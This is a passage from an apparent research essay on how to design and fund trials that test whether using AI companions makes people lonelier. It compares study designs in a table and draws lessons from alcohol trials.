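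AI companions also change during a trial. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If a company made its companion warmer halfway through a trial, the comparison between groups would still be fair, but it would measure the effect of two versions mixed together. People who joined in January might also get a different companion from those who joined in June. Assigning people to all four groups in every week of recruitment would keep this from favouring one group.

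Researchers could avoid updates by running an openly available model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did, but people might be using something quite different by the time the study is published. A study companion may also be a poor substitute for one a heavy user already knows. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's early responses to a new study agent largely mirrored their experiences with their own companions. Heavy users should therefore keep their usual product, while non-users could receive one that isn't updated during the study.

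### Assigning heavy use and withholding a companion

Researchers can study heavy use without telling anyone to chat for three hours a day, which would be hard to defend when they suspect that so much use is harmful. The unrestricted group can include people who already use AI that much, with no instruction to continue. If evidence of harm emerged during the trial, the researchers would have to tell these participants.

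Asking lonely non-users to start is harder to judge. *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease*, by the researchers behind UNATI, says doctors should never advise older abstainers to start drinking to protect their hearts. But alcohol causes cancer, and using a chatbot for up to half an hour a day has no comparable known danger. A trial is also easier to justify when nobody knows which group will do better, which is the case here because the results so far conflict. Researchers running such a trial should still tell people that the largest trial of daily personal conversations with AI left participants slightly lonelier.

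Taking the companion away could harm heavy users. To limit this risk, researchers could reduce use over several weeks, let people resume whenever they wanted and exclude anyone at risk of suicide. But the results wouldn't apply to the excluded people, who may be the ones a companion affects most, for better or worse.

The trial would be much too small to measure rare harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a group of 1,560, that is two or three people, and doubling the rate would add only two or three more. Researchers would need company records or clinical reports to study such cases.

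Researchers would still have to protect participants. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval and monitored participants' welfare throughout. UNATI has an independent safety board of five academics. A board like that could stop an AI trial early if people in one group were clearly getting worse.

### Who could run and pay for it

A university can recruit several thousand people but depends on companies for complete usage records. *How AI Companionship Develops* treats limited access to data from commercial companion apps as a major obstacle to research. Governments can also run trials, and the UK AI Security Institute took part in Kirk and colleagues' work.

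AI companies are best placed to test the right arm. Online services routinely run thousands of randomized tests a year, according to *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment*. A company could offer a one-hour daily limit to a random half of its heaviest adult users and survey both halves about loneliness six months later. It would have exact records of use on its own product and could include enough people to detect small effects. It couldn't see whether users moved to a competitor when they reached the limit, and it couldn't test the left arm, because non-users don't have accounts.

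A company also has a financial interest in the answer. According to court filings by US school districts suing Meta, a 2020 Meta project found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely (Carrier Management, 2025). The districts allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings. If companies publish only the experiments that turn out well for them, readers will get too favourable a picture even if every published experiment is sound.

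The MIT Media Lab's trial with OpenAI had ethics approval and a preregistered plan. Preregistration makes it harder to change the analysis unnoticed, but it doesn't stop a company from blocking publication. A contract could prevent that by giving the university a copy of the data and the right to publish without the company's approval. UNATI's researchers plan to share anonymized data with any qualified researcher who submits a relevant proposal.

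The study should also have independent funding. The US alcohol trial MACH15 collapsed because of how its researchers had obtained industry money, while the European Research Council funds UNATI. *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages* calls for future alcohol trials to be free of conflicts of interest and to count harms as broadly as benefits. Companies that make AI companions could pay into a fund that an independent body controls. Neither they nor charities that campaign against AI companions should choose the study's researchers or the outcomes it measures.

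### What each design can test

Researchers can use cheaper designs to answer parts of the question while a large trial is under way. The table shows which arm of the J each design can test and the main problems that remain.

| Design | Left arm: none or moderate use | Right arm: moderate or heavy use | Main remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One survey that includes non-users | Association only | Association only | Confounding, reverse causation, former users among the non-users |
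| One survey of current users, such as *The Rise of AI Companions* | No | Association only | The same, except that former users are missing altogether |
| Repeated surveys, such as those by Zhang and colleagues | Only if they include people who have never used AI companions | Association over time | Events between surveys, drop-out |
| Target trial emulation | Yes, with new users | Yes, with heavy users who cut down | Unmeasured reasons for starting or cutting down |
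| Posts before and after first mention of a companion, as in Yuan and colleagues | Any use compared with none | No | Crises around the first mention, unknown amount of use |
| Sudden platform change | Rarely | Yes, if it limits heavy use | Grief or anger at the change, switching to other products |
| Trial of different chatbot styles, such as that by Kirk and colleagues | No | No | Assigns the chatbot's manner, not the amount of use |
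| Trial of stopping, such as that by Zhao and colleagues | For moderate users who stop | No, unless one group only cuts down | Lasting effects of past use, expectations |
| Trial of starting, such as the French one | Yes | No | Expectations, effects of the assigned topics |
| Random encouragement | Yes, if it brings in only non-users and limits their use | Yes, if it only leads heavy users to cut down | Low take-up, effects of the encouragement itself |
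| Company trial of usage caps | No | Yes | Switching to other products, unpublished results |
| Four-group trial with non-users and heavy users | Yes, best in non-users | Yes, best in heavy users | Expectations, uneven drop-out, rare or slow harms |
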